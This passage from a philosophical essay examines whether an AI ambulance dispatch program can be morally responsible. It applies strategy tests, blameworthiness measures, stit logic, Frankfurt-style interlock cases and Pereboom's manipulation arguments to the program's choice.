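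Anyone who finds this unacceptable could question the sense of "can" involved. Haji admits that on a conditional analysis, determinism would not take away the ability to do otherwise, but he replies that it takes away the opportunity, because anything that prevents an agent from using a skill, even something inside the agent, removes its opportunity to use it. This stretches the word "opportunity" too far. A diner who orders red wine because she prefers it still has an opportunity to order white. If we understand opportunity as Vranas does, as a situation that lets an agent use its ability, the dispatch program had an opportunity to send the ambulance to A, and determinism by itself doesn't rule out unfulfilled obligations.

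### Do random numbers help?

Suppose the dispatch program sends the ambulance to the lower-scoring address on one night in a hundred, chosen at random, as in the example of exploration. If a seeded generator produces its random numbers, the consequence argument applies as before, with the seed included in P₀.

If the program instead used a device that measures radioactive decay, and such decay is pure chance, the program's state and inputs would no longer determine its choice, so step 1 of the argument would be false. If we could return the world to the same state 1,000 times, the ambulance would go to B about 990 times and to A about 10 times. The program could then have sent the ambulance to A even in the strictest sense, with the complete past and the laws of nature held fixed.

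But it is hard to see this as something the program could *do*. If random numbers decided where the ambulance went, nothing about the program would explain why it went to A on some nights and not others. The general objection is that an act that happens by chance isn't under the agent's control, so the agent doesn't perform it freely. Van Inwagen calls this the Mind argument, after the journal *Mind*, where versions of it often appeared, according to the article *Peter van Inwagen*.

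List faces the same objection, because on his account too the agent's macro-state doesn't determine what the agent does. He replies that an action can be possible without being rational. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he could have renounced it, but only refusing fit his convictions, so his refusal wasn't a fluke. This explains why the program isn't merely lucky when it follows its scores, but it doesn't explain how the program could have chosen A except by a fluke. List accepts that agents often can't do otherwise in a way they would endorse.

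Chance is less of a problem when an agent has equally good reasons for two actions. If A and B had the same score, the program could use radioactive decay to pick one. Whichever address it chose, its reasons would support the choice. Some libertarians, who believe that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism, look for this kind of indeterminism in the brain. Robert Kane, for example, links it to quantum events there. It is unclear whether such events have large enough effects to influence what people do. Even if they did, the agent's reasons would explain why it chose one of the two actions, but not why it chose that one instead of the other.

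Whether a program gets its random numbers from a seed or from radioactive decay matters a great deal to an incompatibilist, but less to List, whose model allows chance to appear at the macro-level of a deterministic world. Suppose two towns use the same dispatch program, which sends the ambulance to the lower-scoring address on one night in a hundred. One town's copy uses a seed and the other's uses radioactive decay. Only the second copy could have acted differently from exactly the same state. But neither copy controls which nights are the exceptions, so a patient's relative would have no better reason to blame one than the other.

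## How is "could have prevented it" used to assign responsibility?

AI researchers who study responsibility rarely ask whether a program's alternatives are real. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, say in a footnote that they ignore determinism and assume that agents always have choices. On that assumption, a computer can apply the principle of alternative possibilities as a test to a description of who could do what, and when.

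### The strategy test

A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does at each point where it has to act. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) and *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) both use this definition and represent a decision as a tree, much as stit logic does, with an outcome at the end of each branch.

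A computer finds where an agent had a strategy for preventing the harm by working backwards from the ends of the tree of possible events. It marks every ending without the harm. Then it marks every earlier point from which the agent can guarantee that events move next to a marked point, and repeats this step until it finds no new points to mark. The agent is responsible if events passed through a marked point and still ended in harm.

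Naumov and Tao apply the test to the launch of American Minuteman II missiles, which requires an order from the president and then two officers turning their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because each of them alone could have stopped it. But if an enemy attacks and the president gives no order, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, since the president could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys.

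In the dispatch example, suppose the road to B is blocked and nobody survives. The program could have guaranteed a survivor by sending the ambulance to A, so by this test it is responsible, even though B had the higher expected value. The test doesn't depend on probabilities, so the program would be just as responsible if the chance of a clear road had been 0.99.

Whether an agent is responsible depends on how we describe the outcome. With one ambulance and two calls, someone was going to die whatever the program did, so it is not responsible for the fact that somebody died. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) considers a similar problem, in which each factory must dump waste into one of two lakes. A factory can always spare a particular lake by polluting the other, so the paper defines the harm as the death of the fish in any lake.

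As in stit logic, responsibility also depends on which actions the modeller puts in the tree. If the dispatch program had only one action, it could never be responsible for anything.

A more serious difficulty is that the principle of alternative possibilities gives only a necessary condition for responsibility, while this test treats the ability to prevent an outcome as sufficient. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light in his first car and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit him from behind. Driving on would have prevented the collision, so by the test the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not. This seems unfair to the uncle, who was obeying the law. The verdict depends partly on starting the model when the light turns yellow. If the model started a minute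 earlier, when the lorry driver could have kept a safe distance, the driver might be responsible too.

### When the agent has to know the strategy

Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. The other straw would have given the opposite result, so by the simple test he is responsible for the result he gets. Naumov and Tao reject this conclusion. They require the agent to know a strategy for preventing the result, which means that the same action must prevent it in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the actual one.

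They allow one exception, for an agent that loses track of where it is. It still counts as knowing how to get the result if every action it could take in the meantime leads to a point where it knows what to do. This covers agents that forget things, such as jurors whom a judge has told to disregard some of the evidence.

The requirement excuses the dispatch program in one situation but not in another. Suppose the road to B is already either clear or blocked when the program decides. If it sends the ambulance to A and the road was clear, it had a way to save the two people at B but couldn't know that it would work, so it is not responsible for their deaths. If it sends the ambulance to B and the road was blocked, it has no such excuse, because it could tell from its own figures that sending the ambulance to A would guarantee a survivor in either case.

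### Harm for which nobody is responsible

A *responsibility gap* is a set of outcomes for which no individual agent is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories on a river, here called North and South. Killing the fish takes 15 kg of pollutant, and each factory has 20 kg, so either could kill them on its own. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish live, because the other might dump its pollutant. If North decides first and South knows what it did, South can sometimes save the fish.

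| North | South | Fish | Responsible if they decide together | Responsible if North decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | Live | – | – |
| Holds back | Dumps | Die | Nobody | South |
| Dumps | Holds back | Die | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | Nobody |

The third row is hard to accept. North alone killed the fish, but it is not responsible, because when North made its decision, South might still have killed them.

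Having agents decide in order made this gap smaller, and doing so can sometimes remove a gap. In Jiang and Naumov's paper on gaps and diffusion, a dance team of one woman and two men must send the woman and one of the men to an opening ceremony in costumes of the same colour. If all three choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the organisers disqualify the team. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible for a failure. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) also treats this shared responsibility as a defect, because each agent may leave the problem to the others or blame them afterwards.

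Another remedy is to hold responsible the agent who made the harm certain. Mohsen and Naumov describe a form of responsibility, based on deliberative stit, that does this. When agents act in turn, the agent whose action removed the last possibility of avoiding a harm is responsible for *seeing to* it. North is then responsible whenever it dumps its pollutant, which seems right.

Shi thinks that an agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome only if, besides removing the last possibility of avoiding it, the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start and never lost that ability. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient in mortal danger for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor deserves no praise for ensuring that the patient lived, since the patient could have died on any of those days. When only two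 agents take turns and the outcome was not inevitable, at least one of them is always responsible for it, either counterfactually or for seeing to it.

With three agents, there can still be a gap. In 2014 Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana, petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if a state board recommended it, but legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor decide alone. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the petition. None of the three could have guaranteed Beach's release at any point. The board's denial would have ensured that he stayed in prison, but the board could not have guaranteed this from the start, because the legislature might have taken away its power. By Shi's definitions, nobody would have been responsible. In fact, the Montana House of Representatives approved the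 bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

The legislature could not have guaranteed Beach's release, but it could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for the decision by letting the governor make it alone. An agent is *second-order responsible* for a harm if nobody is counterfactually responsible for it and the agent could have prevented that situation. North is second-order responsible in the last two rows of the table because, if it had held back, the fish could have died only through South's choice, and South would have been responsible.

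Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* gives the example of a missing conference review. A reviewer who ignores an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the conference assigned the paper to nobody, the chair is second-order responsible. But if the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

There can also be higher orders of responsibility. Suppose a third factory, East, also has 20 kg and decides after North and South. If only East dumps its pollutant, it is counterfactually responsible for the dead fish. If North doesn't dump and South does, South is second-order responsible. If North dumps, no one is responsible in either of these ways, but North is third-order responsible because it could have guaranteed that someone would be.

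Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, and could together have avoided the harm, at least one of them is always responsible at order n or lower. Shi had already proved that responsibility gaps disappear at a high enough order, but for n agents with two actions each, that result guarantees this only at order 2ⁿ − 1. For the three factories, Shi's bound is order 7, while Jiang and Naumov's is order 3.

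The main alternative is to hold groups responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. If North holds back and the other two dump, that group is South and East. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because it singles out South. However, an agent's order can depend more on when it acts than on what it does. North is only third-order responsible for putting 20 kg of poison in the river, while East is responsible in the ordinary sense for doing the same thing last. Treating a higher order as a lesser degree of blame would therefore be unfair to East.

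### Finding gaps and designing them out

Finding the gaps is easy if someone has already drawn the whole tree. Shi's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the length of the logical formula it checks. But 30 agents with two actions each produce over a billion endings, so it is more practical to describe the decision with a short formula, such as "neither North nor South dumps". Finding the gaps from that formula is much harder.

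There is no gap only if *for every* harmful combination of actions *there is* an agent with an action that would have avoided the harm *for every* choice the later agents might make. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this is Π₃-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem about such formulas with this pattern of three alternating parts. No known method can quickly solve all cases of even some problems with a single "for every", and computer scientists expect each further alternation to make them harder.

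Checking that no harm ever has more than one responsible agent is Π₂-complete, one alternation fewer than checking for gaps. Checking for gaps and diffusion together is also only Π₂-complete, so it is, surprisingly, easier in this sense to check that every harm has exactly one responsible agent than to check that it has at least one. If responsibility up to order d counts, checking for gaps is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so allowing second-order responsibility requires five alternating parts. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular committee or group of programs may be easy to check.

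Naumov and Tao consider decisions with two possible results, where everyone knows what the others have done. They describe when such a decision leaves no gaps, meaning that someone is responsible for every result, good or bad. This holds if and only if every course of events includes a point where one agent could guarantee either result. For instance, if a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three who vote by secret ballot, the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are never responsible.

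The condition is weaker if someone has to be responsible only when harm occurs. If North and South had 10 kg each, the fish would die only if both dumped their pollutant, and both would then be responsible. But neither could guarantee that the fish would die, so neither would have the dean's power over the result.

Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard instead of a defect. In their example, two AI agents each control three of the six factories around three lakes. Each factory can dump its waste in either of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories connected to it dump there. Either agent can prevent this by sending one portion of waste to each lake, because the other agent can add at most two portions to any lake, one short of the four needed to kill the fish. If the fish die, both agents could therefore have prevented it.

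They prove that if control can be divided so that at least k agents are responsible for every harm, then k agents are enough. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the decision graph. With two responsible agents, the fish are safe as long as either agent uses its strategy. This protects against a single faulty or rogue agent, but two copies of the same program might make the same mistake.

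### How much difference an alternative would have made

The strategy test does not distinguish small risks from large ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* does, by asking how much less likely the outcome would have been if the agent had acted differently. Let φ be the outcome, a the action and a′ an alternative. The difference that a makes is

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

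where an intervention sets the action in each case. If c(a) is the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

When there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest result among them. The constant N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. Cost can include effort, time, distress or danger. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference in probability is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's degree of blameworthiness close to 0.

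In the dispatch example, let φ be the outcome that nobody survives. Its probability is 0.4 if the ambulance goes to B and 0 if it goes to A, so the degree of blameworthiness for choosing B is 0.4 before accounting for cost. If A costs 0.2 more than B, the degree falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.32 when N = 1, but only to 0.392 when N = 10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The extra cost could represent the lower expected number of lives saved at A, although this stretches their notion of cost, which they illustrate mainly with burdens on the agent.

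The degree depends only on what was likely before the action, so it would still be 0.4 if the road had turned out to be clear. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the agent should have had, rather than the agent's own, in cases such as a drunk driver who thinks an accident unlikely or a doctor who is unaware of a drug's dangers because he didn't read the warnings. If the ambulance service had ignored a report that put the chance of a clear road at 0.1, the degree before cost would be 0.9.

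The measure also applies to one outcome at a time, which matters for the relative's complaint. The person at A is certain to die if the ambulance goes to B and certain to live if it goes to A, so before any adjustment for cost, the program's degree of blameworthiness for that death is 1, however good its reasons were. If it had chosen A, its degree of blameworthiness for the deaths of the two people at B would have been 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept results like these, including that someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death. They think a judgement of moral responsibility must also consider what the agent caused and intended.

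Groups cause problems for this measure too. If every fisherman in a fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, none of them can make much difference, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness when the stocks collapse, but the fleet considered as a single agent has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame with an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern. In a vote, that measure gives each voter a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before the voter's own became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

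Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility by the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages what each agent adds to every possible group of the others. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. The first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second a 0.6 chance. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, 0.6 if only the second does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do. The shares are

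First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, which is how much the cars could have reduced the probability of a crash. Under the strategy test, neither car would be responsible, because neither could have guaranteed that there would be no crash.

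### Causing, knowing and intending

A dispatcher who overlooks a call, one who knowingly ignores it and one who wants the caller to die may all have had the same alternatives. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, uses stit logic to separate causal, informational and motivational responsibility, roughly causing an outcome, causing it knowingly and causing it intentionally. Each has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. In the table, K means "the agent knows that", I means "the agent intends that", [α] means "agent α sees to it that" and ◇ means "it is possible that".

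| Responsibility for φ | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ and ◇[α]¬φ | φ and ◇[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K[α]φ and ◇K[α]¬φ | φ, K¬[α]¬φ and ◇K[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | The same, and I[α]φ | The same, and I¬[α]¬φ |

Every entry requires that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome, and all but the causal ones require that it could have done so knowingly. For a single choice, passive causal responsibility is the same as the strategy test, so it is just as lenient. If North and South decide at the same time and North dumps its pollutant, North guarantees that the fish die. But it could not have guaranteed that they live, so it is not responsible in any of the six ways.

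Suppose the dispatch program sends the ambulance to B, a tree then falls across the road, and nobody survives. The program has no active responsibility for this, because when it chose B, two people might still have lived. It has passive causal responsibility, because it could have guaranteed a survivor by choosing A. If we count its stored figures as knowledge, it also has passive informational responsibility, because those figures showed that choosing A would certainly save someone and choosing B might not.

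Whether the program has motivational responsibility depends on whether it intended not to guarantee a survivor. In the ordinary sense of "intend" it did not, since it was trying to save two people. But in this logic an agent intends whatever is true in all the situations it aims at. The program aimed at situations in which both people at B live, and in all of them it had taken the gamble. The logic therefore implies that it intended not to guarantee a survivor, even though this was a foreseen drawback of its plan rather than the purpose.

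Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention avoids this. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome only if it would not have taken the action if the action made no difference to that outcome. The dispatch program would have chosen B even if the person at A had not needed help to survive, so it did not intend that person's death. It would not have chosen B if its choice made no difference to whether the two people there lived, so it did intend to affect whether they lived.

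Ramírez Abarca also ranks blame by what the agent ought to have done. Blame for failing to do something is highest if the agent ought to have done it both objectively and subjectively, lower if only subjectively, lower still if only objectively, and absent if neither. If the road was already blocked, the program ought to have chosen A only in the objective sense, so its blame is at the third of these four levels. The ranking does not include the expected-value "ought", which the program fulfilled.

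### Is the system a moral agent?

These definitions apply to anything a modeller represents as having choices. A valve that opened at random could have prevented a flood by staying shut, so by the strategy test it is responsible for the flood. Requiring knowledge doesn't necessarily exclude the valve, because a water sensor could give it knowledge in the sense these models use.

Naumov and Tao distinguish two meanings of "responsibility gap". In the first, a group decision leaves no individual with the power to prevent a harm. In the second, an individual had that power but is not a moral agent, as with small children, animals and, in many people's view, AI systems. Their theorems concern only the first. Mu and Najib likewise say that they are not formalising moral responsibility.

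If the dispatch program is not a moral agent, the relative needs someone else to answer the complaint. Shi compares autonomous agents with children and suggests that designers could bear secondary responsibility for what the agents do, as guardians may for children. In a footnote to their paper on gaps and diffusion, Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for artificial agents' actions should probably pass to the agents' owners and manufacturers.

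## Can an agent be responsible without alternatives, or for choices its designer fixed?

Under the strategy test, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it had a way to prevent it. Naumov and Tao, and also Shi, attribute the idea behind the test to Frankfurt, although Frankfurt rejected the principle of alternative possibilities. He described cases in which an agent has no alternative, but the lack of one does not affect what the agent does.

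### Jones, Black and the interlock

Frankfurt starts with a case in which Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he isn't responsible. If he acts on his earlier decision, he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even if the threat alone would have been enough to make him do it. Frankfurt infers that coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did.

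A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man, Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain, and make him decide and act as Black wishes. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, because he would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there.

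In a footnote, Frankfurt allows a programmed machine to take Black's place. Suppose someone has fitted the dispatch program with an interlock that checks the chance of a clear road before the program does and changes any figure of 0.5 or lower to 0.6. The program can then never select A. On the night in question the figure is already 0.6, so the interlock does nothing. The program compares 1.0 with 1.2 and selects B, just as it would have without the interlock.

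The interlock has to work before the program selects an option. If it only changed "A" to "B" in outgoing messages, the program could still have selected A. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on alternative possibilities points out, Locke's man in the locked room could have decided to try to leave, so his decision to stay is not an example of responsibility without alternatives.

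### Does the idle interlock matter?

Suppose two towns use the same dispatch program, but only one has the interlock. Both programs receive the same figures and send their ambulance to B, and in both towns the person at A dies. By the strategy test, the program without the interlock is responsible for this death because it could have selected A. The other program isn't, although it went through the same steps.

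A test based on causation avoids this difference. On the definition that Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. To apply the causal condition, let P be 1 if the program selects B from the original figures, I be 1 if the interlock steps in, and D be 1 if the person at A dies. Then

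I = 1 − P

D = max(P, I)

| | P | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P set to 0, interlock free to act | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P set to 0, interlock held idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the program could not have prevented the death. But Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causation in a way that lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change the action. The interlock was idle, and if we hold it idle, the death depends on the program's selection, which therefore counts as a cause. Beckers works through a case with the same structure, in which Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith. Beckers finds that the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death on this definition and on two others, including the one he prefers.

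The third row describes a case that cannot occur while the interlock works, because the device would always intervene. The row can still be used to find out what the program contributed. Frankfurt reasons the same way when he points out that Jones would have come to act just as he did if Black had been absent.

The program also meets Beckers's condition about beliefs, which requires an alternative only in the program's own beliefs about the situation. It has no information about the interlock, so it assigns a probability of 1 to the death of the person at A if it selects B, and 0 if it selects A.

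The program would still be responsible if it knew about the interlock. The death would then be certain either way, but under the definition's second clause, an agent is responsible if it could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The program could have done this by selecting A, which would have left the interlock to cause the death. Beckers added the clause because of firing squads in which each member knows that the others will shoot. Without it, nobody in the squad would be responsible. The clause also makes North and South both responsible when each dumps enough pollutant to kill the fish. The clause is harder to accept for the dispatch program, which would save nobody by leaving the interlock to send the ambulance to B. But Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on whether the outcome was better or worse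 than the alternative.

The relative's complaint is about something the program didn't do, and responsibility for omissions may follow a different rule. In an example of van Inwagen's, Bob sees robbers beating a man and decides not to bother calling the police. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob may be to blame for not trying, but he doesn't seem responsible for failing to call. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to perform the omitted act, while responsibility for an action doesn't require the ability to avoid it. On that view, the program with the interlock could be responsible for sending the ambulance to B but not for failing to send it to A.

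They later withdrew this distinction. The encyclopedia entry describes a lifeguard, Luke, who is too lazy even to try to save a drowning swimmer. If he had considered trying, fear would have paralysed him, but he never considers it, so he never feels the fear. Luke seems responsible for not trying, although he could not have tried. The interlock resembles Luke's fear, and a broken radio resembles Bob's dead phones.

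### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

Some defenders of the principle look for an alternative that Black can't remove. The philosopher Margery Naylor argues that Jones could at least have avoided doing it *on his own*, since Black might have had to make him do it. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can explain responsibility. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he does without interference.

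Naylor's side can answer that the alternative matters because it indicates that nothing had determined Jones's decision in advance. The same answer does not work for the dispatch program, because given its code and the figure of 0.6, it was never going to need the interlock. In the strictest sense of "could", it lacked even this flicker of an alternative.

Other defenders say that Jones kept the general ability to decide differently, because Black never touched his brain. The program likewise keeps the code for selecting A. If the principle requires only general ability, Frankfurt's case doesn't refute it, and determinism doesn't threaten responsibility either. But this makes the principle much weaker. A tennis player who is miles from any court still has the general ability to serve, yet nobody would blame her for failing to do so.

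### The dilemma defence

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet have a more powerful objection. To step in in time, Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to make the decision Black doesn't want. Suppose there is no twitch, so Black does nothing. If the missing twitch guarantees that Jones will decide as Black wishes, something before the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones could still have decided otherwise, even though he didn't twitch.

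The interlock checks the figure for the road, which together with the code guarantees what the program will select. An incompatibilist therefore has no reason to accept that the program is responsible. If radioactive decay could change the selection at the last moment, the figure would no longer guarantee it, but the program might then select A after the interlock had checked the figure.

Fischer replies that even if Jones isn't responsible, Black's presence isn't the reason, because something that has no influence on a decision can't excuse it. This seems right about the interlock, so whether we blame the program or excuse it, we should judge it the same way in both towns. An incompatibilist can still object that the program had no alternatives in either town, so comparing the towns doesn't show whether losing its alternatives would have made a difference.

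Later cases try to remove Jones's alternatives without determining his decision. In one by Pereboom, Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe choose to evade the tax if it detected such a reason. No such reason occurs to him, and he evades the tax without the device intervening. The absence of a moral reason doesn't determine his choice, because one could have occurred to him at any moment before he chose. That possibility was an alternative, but it would only have triggered the device.

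David Hunt's version uses no signs. Jones's deliberation is not deterministic, but something has blocked every neural pathway except the one that his deliberation happens to follow. Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a second process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes it himself then. Critics object that if every other pathway is closed, the decision is determined after all. A programmer who deleted all the code for selecting A would have done something similar, and it's hard to see how the result would differ from a program that can only select B. Pereboom's case avoids this problem because Joe's other pathways stay open until he uses one of them.

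These cases make it doubtful that a lack of alternatives is in itself an excuse, but they don't show that an agent can be responsible when the past determines its decision. Fischer (1982) made this point early, in *Responsibility and Control*, arguing that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's conclusion. Black has no influence on what Jones does, but if determinism is true, the past has brought about every step of Jones's reasoning. Some incompatibilists have therefore stopped asking whether an agent had alternatives and ask instead whether it was the ultimate source of its action. Although the interlock contributed nothing to the selection of B, the engineers' code contributed a great deal.

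Frankfurt proposed replacing the principle of alternative possibilities with a weaker one, under which a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Someone who also did it because he really wanted to may be responsible, even in a deterministic world. To apply this to the dispatch program, we would have to decide whether scoring B higher counts as wanting B.

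### Responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza explain responsibility by the process that actually produced the action, rather than by the agent's alternatives. They distinguish *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, from *guidance control*, which does not. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls and steers it to the right. If she had steered in any other direction, her instructor would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally has guidance control because she steered the car to the right, but she lacks regulative control because she could not have made it go anywhere else.

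On their account, an agent has guidance control if its action comes from its own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. Acting from that mechanism, the agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and in at least one possible situation it must recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. To apply the test, we vary the reasons and ignore the instructor, Black or the interlock. The agent needn't have been able to bring about the situation in which it acts differently, so a deterministic mechanism can pass.

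The dispatch program's scoring procedure passes part of this test because it selects A when the chance of a clear road is 0.4 and B when it is 0.6. The defective version that always scores A at −1,000 fails. But even the working version responds to very little. If a dispatcher had promised the person at A that help was coming, that might be a moral reason to go there, but it would not affect the scores. The program would also use the same procedure if the numbers stood for parcels instead of lives, so it responds to facts that matter morally but not to the reasons they matter.

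Fischer and Ravizza's proposal also requires us to decide what counts as the mechanism. If the interlock is a separate box, it seems natural to ignore it and test the scoring procedure. But an engineer could write the same safeguard as one line of the program's code. The whole program would then select B whatever the original figure was, so it would fail the test, although the scoring procedure inside it would still pass. Frankfurt's reasoning supports testing the procedure alone, because the extra line did nothing that night. But it doesn't provide a general rule for dividing a program into mechanisms. McCarthy and Hayes had a similar difficulty deciding where to separate an agent from its surroundings.

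### Luther's refusal

An agent can apparently be responsible without alternatives even when nobody has installed a hidden device. In 1521 Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, allegedly saying "Here I stand; I can do no other." According to Dennett, Luther took responsibility for his refusal, even though his conscience made any other choice impossible. Dennett also points out that an ordinary person offered money to torture someone has no option but to refuse. People don't withhold praise from someone for finding torture unthinkable.

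The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid gave one answer to cases like Luther's when he discussed the Roman statesman Cato, who people said was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought that this saying, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Another answer is that Luther's earlier choices, which he could have made differently, formed his conscience.

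List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, argue that Luther had an alternative. They distinguish what an agent can do from what it can do *with endorsement*. Their model starts with a tree of the agent's possible futures and adds a function that picks out the futures the agent endorses at each decision. Luther could have stood by his views or not, but he endorsed only the futures in which he did. They conclude that free will requires both an alternative and an endorsed action, but not an alternative that the agent would endorse.

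In decision theory, the endorsed actions can be those with the highest expected value. The dispatch program would endorse only B when the chance of a clear road is 0.6, and both A and B when it is 0.5. An agent may also endorse none of its options, like the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must choose which of her children will be killed. List and Rabinowicz admit that people usually endorse descriptions of what they will do, not complete futures. Rabinowicz (2024), in *Two intuitions about free will*, still thinks the proposal was on the right track but says the formal model needs revising for this reason.

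Their interpretation of Luther is plausible, because people with strong convictions do sometimes betray them under pressure. It fits the dispatch program less well, because the program never acts against its scores. "Can do no other" is more literally true of the program than of Luther. The appeal to earlier choices doesn't show that the program is responsible either, because the engineers chose its rule.

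### Four cases and a zygote

In *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues, 2007), Pereboom argues that agents are not responsible if factors beyond their control determine what they do. He imagines four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In each version, Plum wants to kill her and endorses that desire, and his reasoning would respond to different circumstances. Plum therefore meets the conditions for responsibility that Frankfurt, Fischer and other compatibilists have proposed. The table pairs each case with a rough counterpart for the dispatch program.

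| | What determines Plum's decision | Counterpart for the dispatch program |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment | Operators adjust its calculations while it runs |
| Case 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time | Engineers write its scoring rule before delivery |
| Case 3 | His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist | The ambulance service trains it on past decisions |
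| Case 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world | Its rule results from a physical process that nobody planned |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him from moment to moment. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. If that is right, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

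Mele's zygote argument involves only one designer and one intervention. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms will lead to it and assembles them into a zygote in a woman called Mary. The zygote becomes Ernie, who grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. When the time comes, he deliberates rationally, decides what is best and brings about the event. If the way Diana made Ernie means that he isn't responsible, and if his origin is not relevantly different from that of any other zygote in a deterministic universe, then nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele does not endorse this conclusion, but he thinks compatibilists have to answer the argument.

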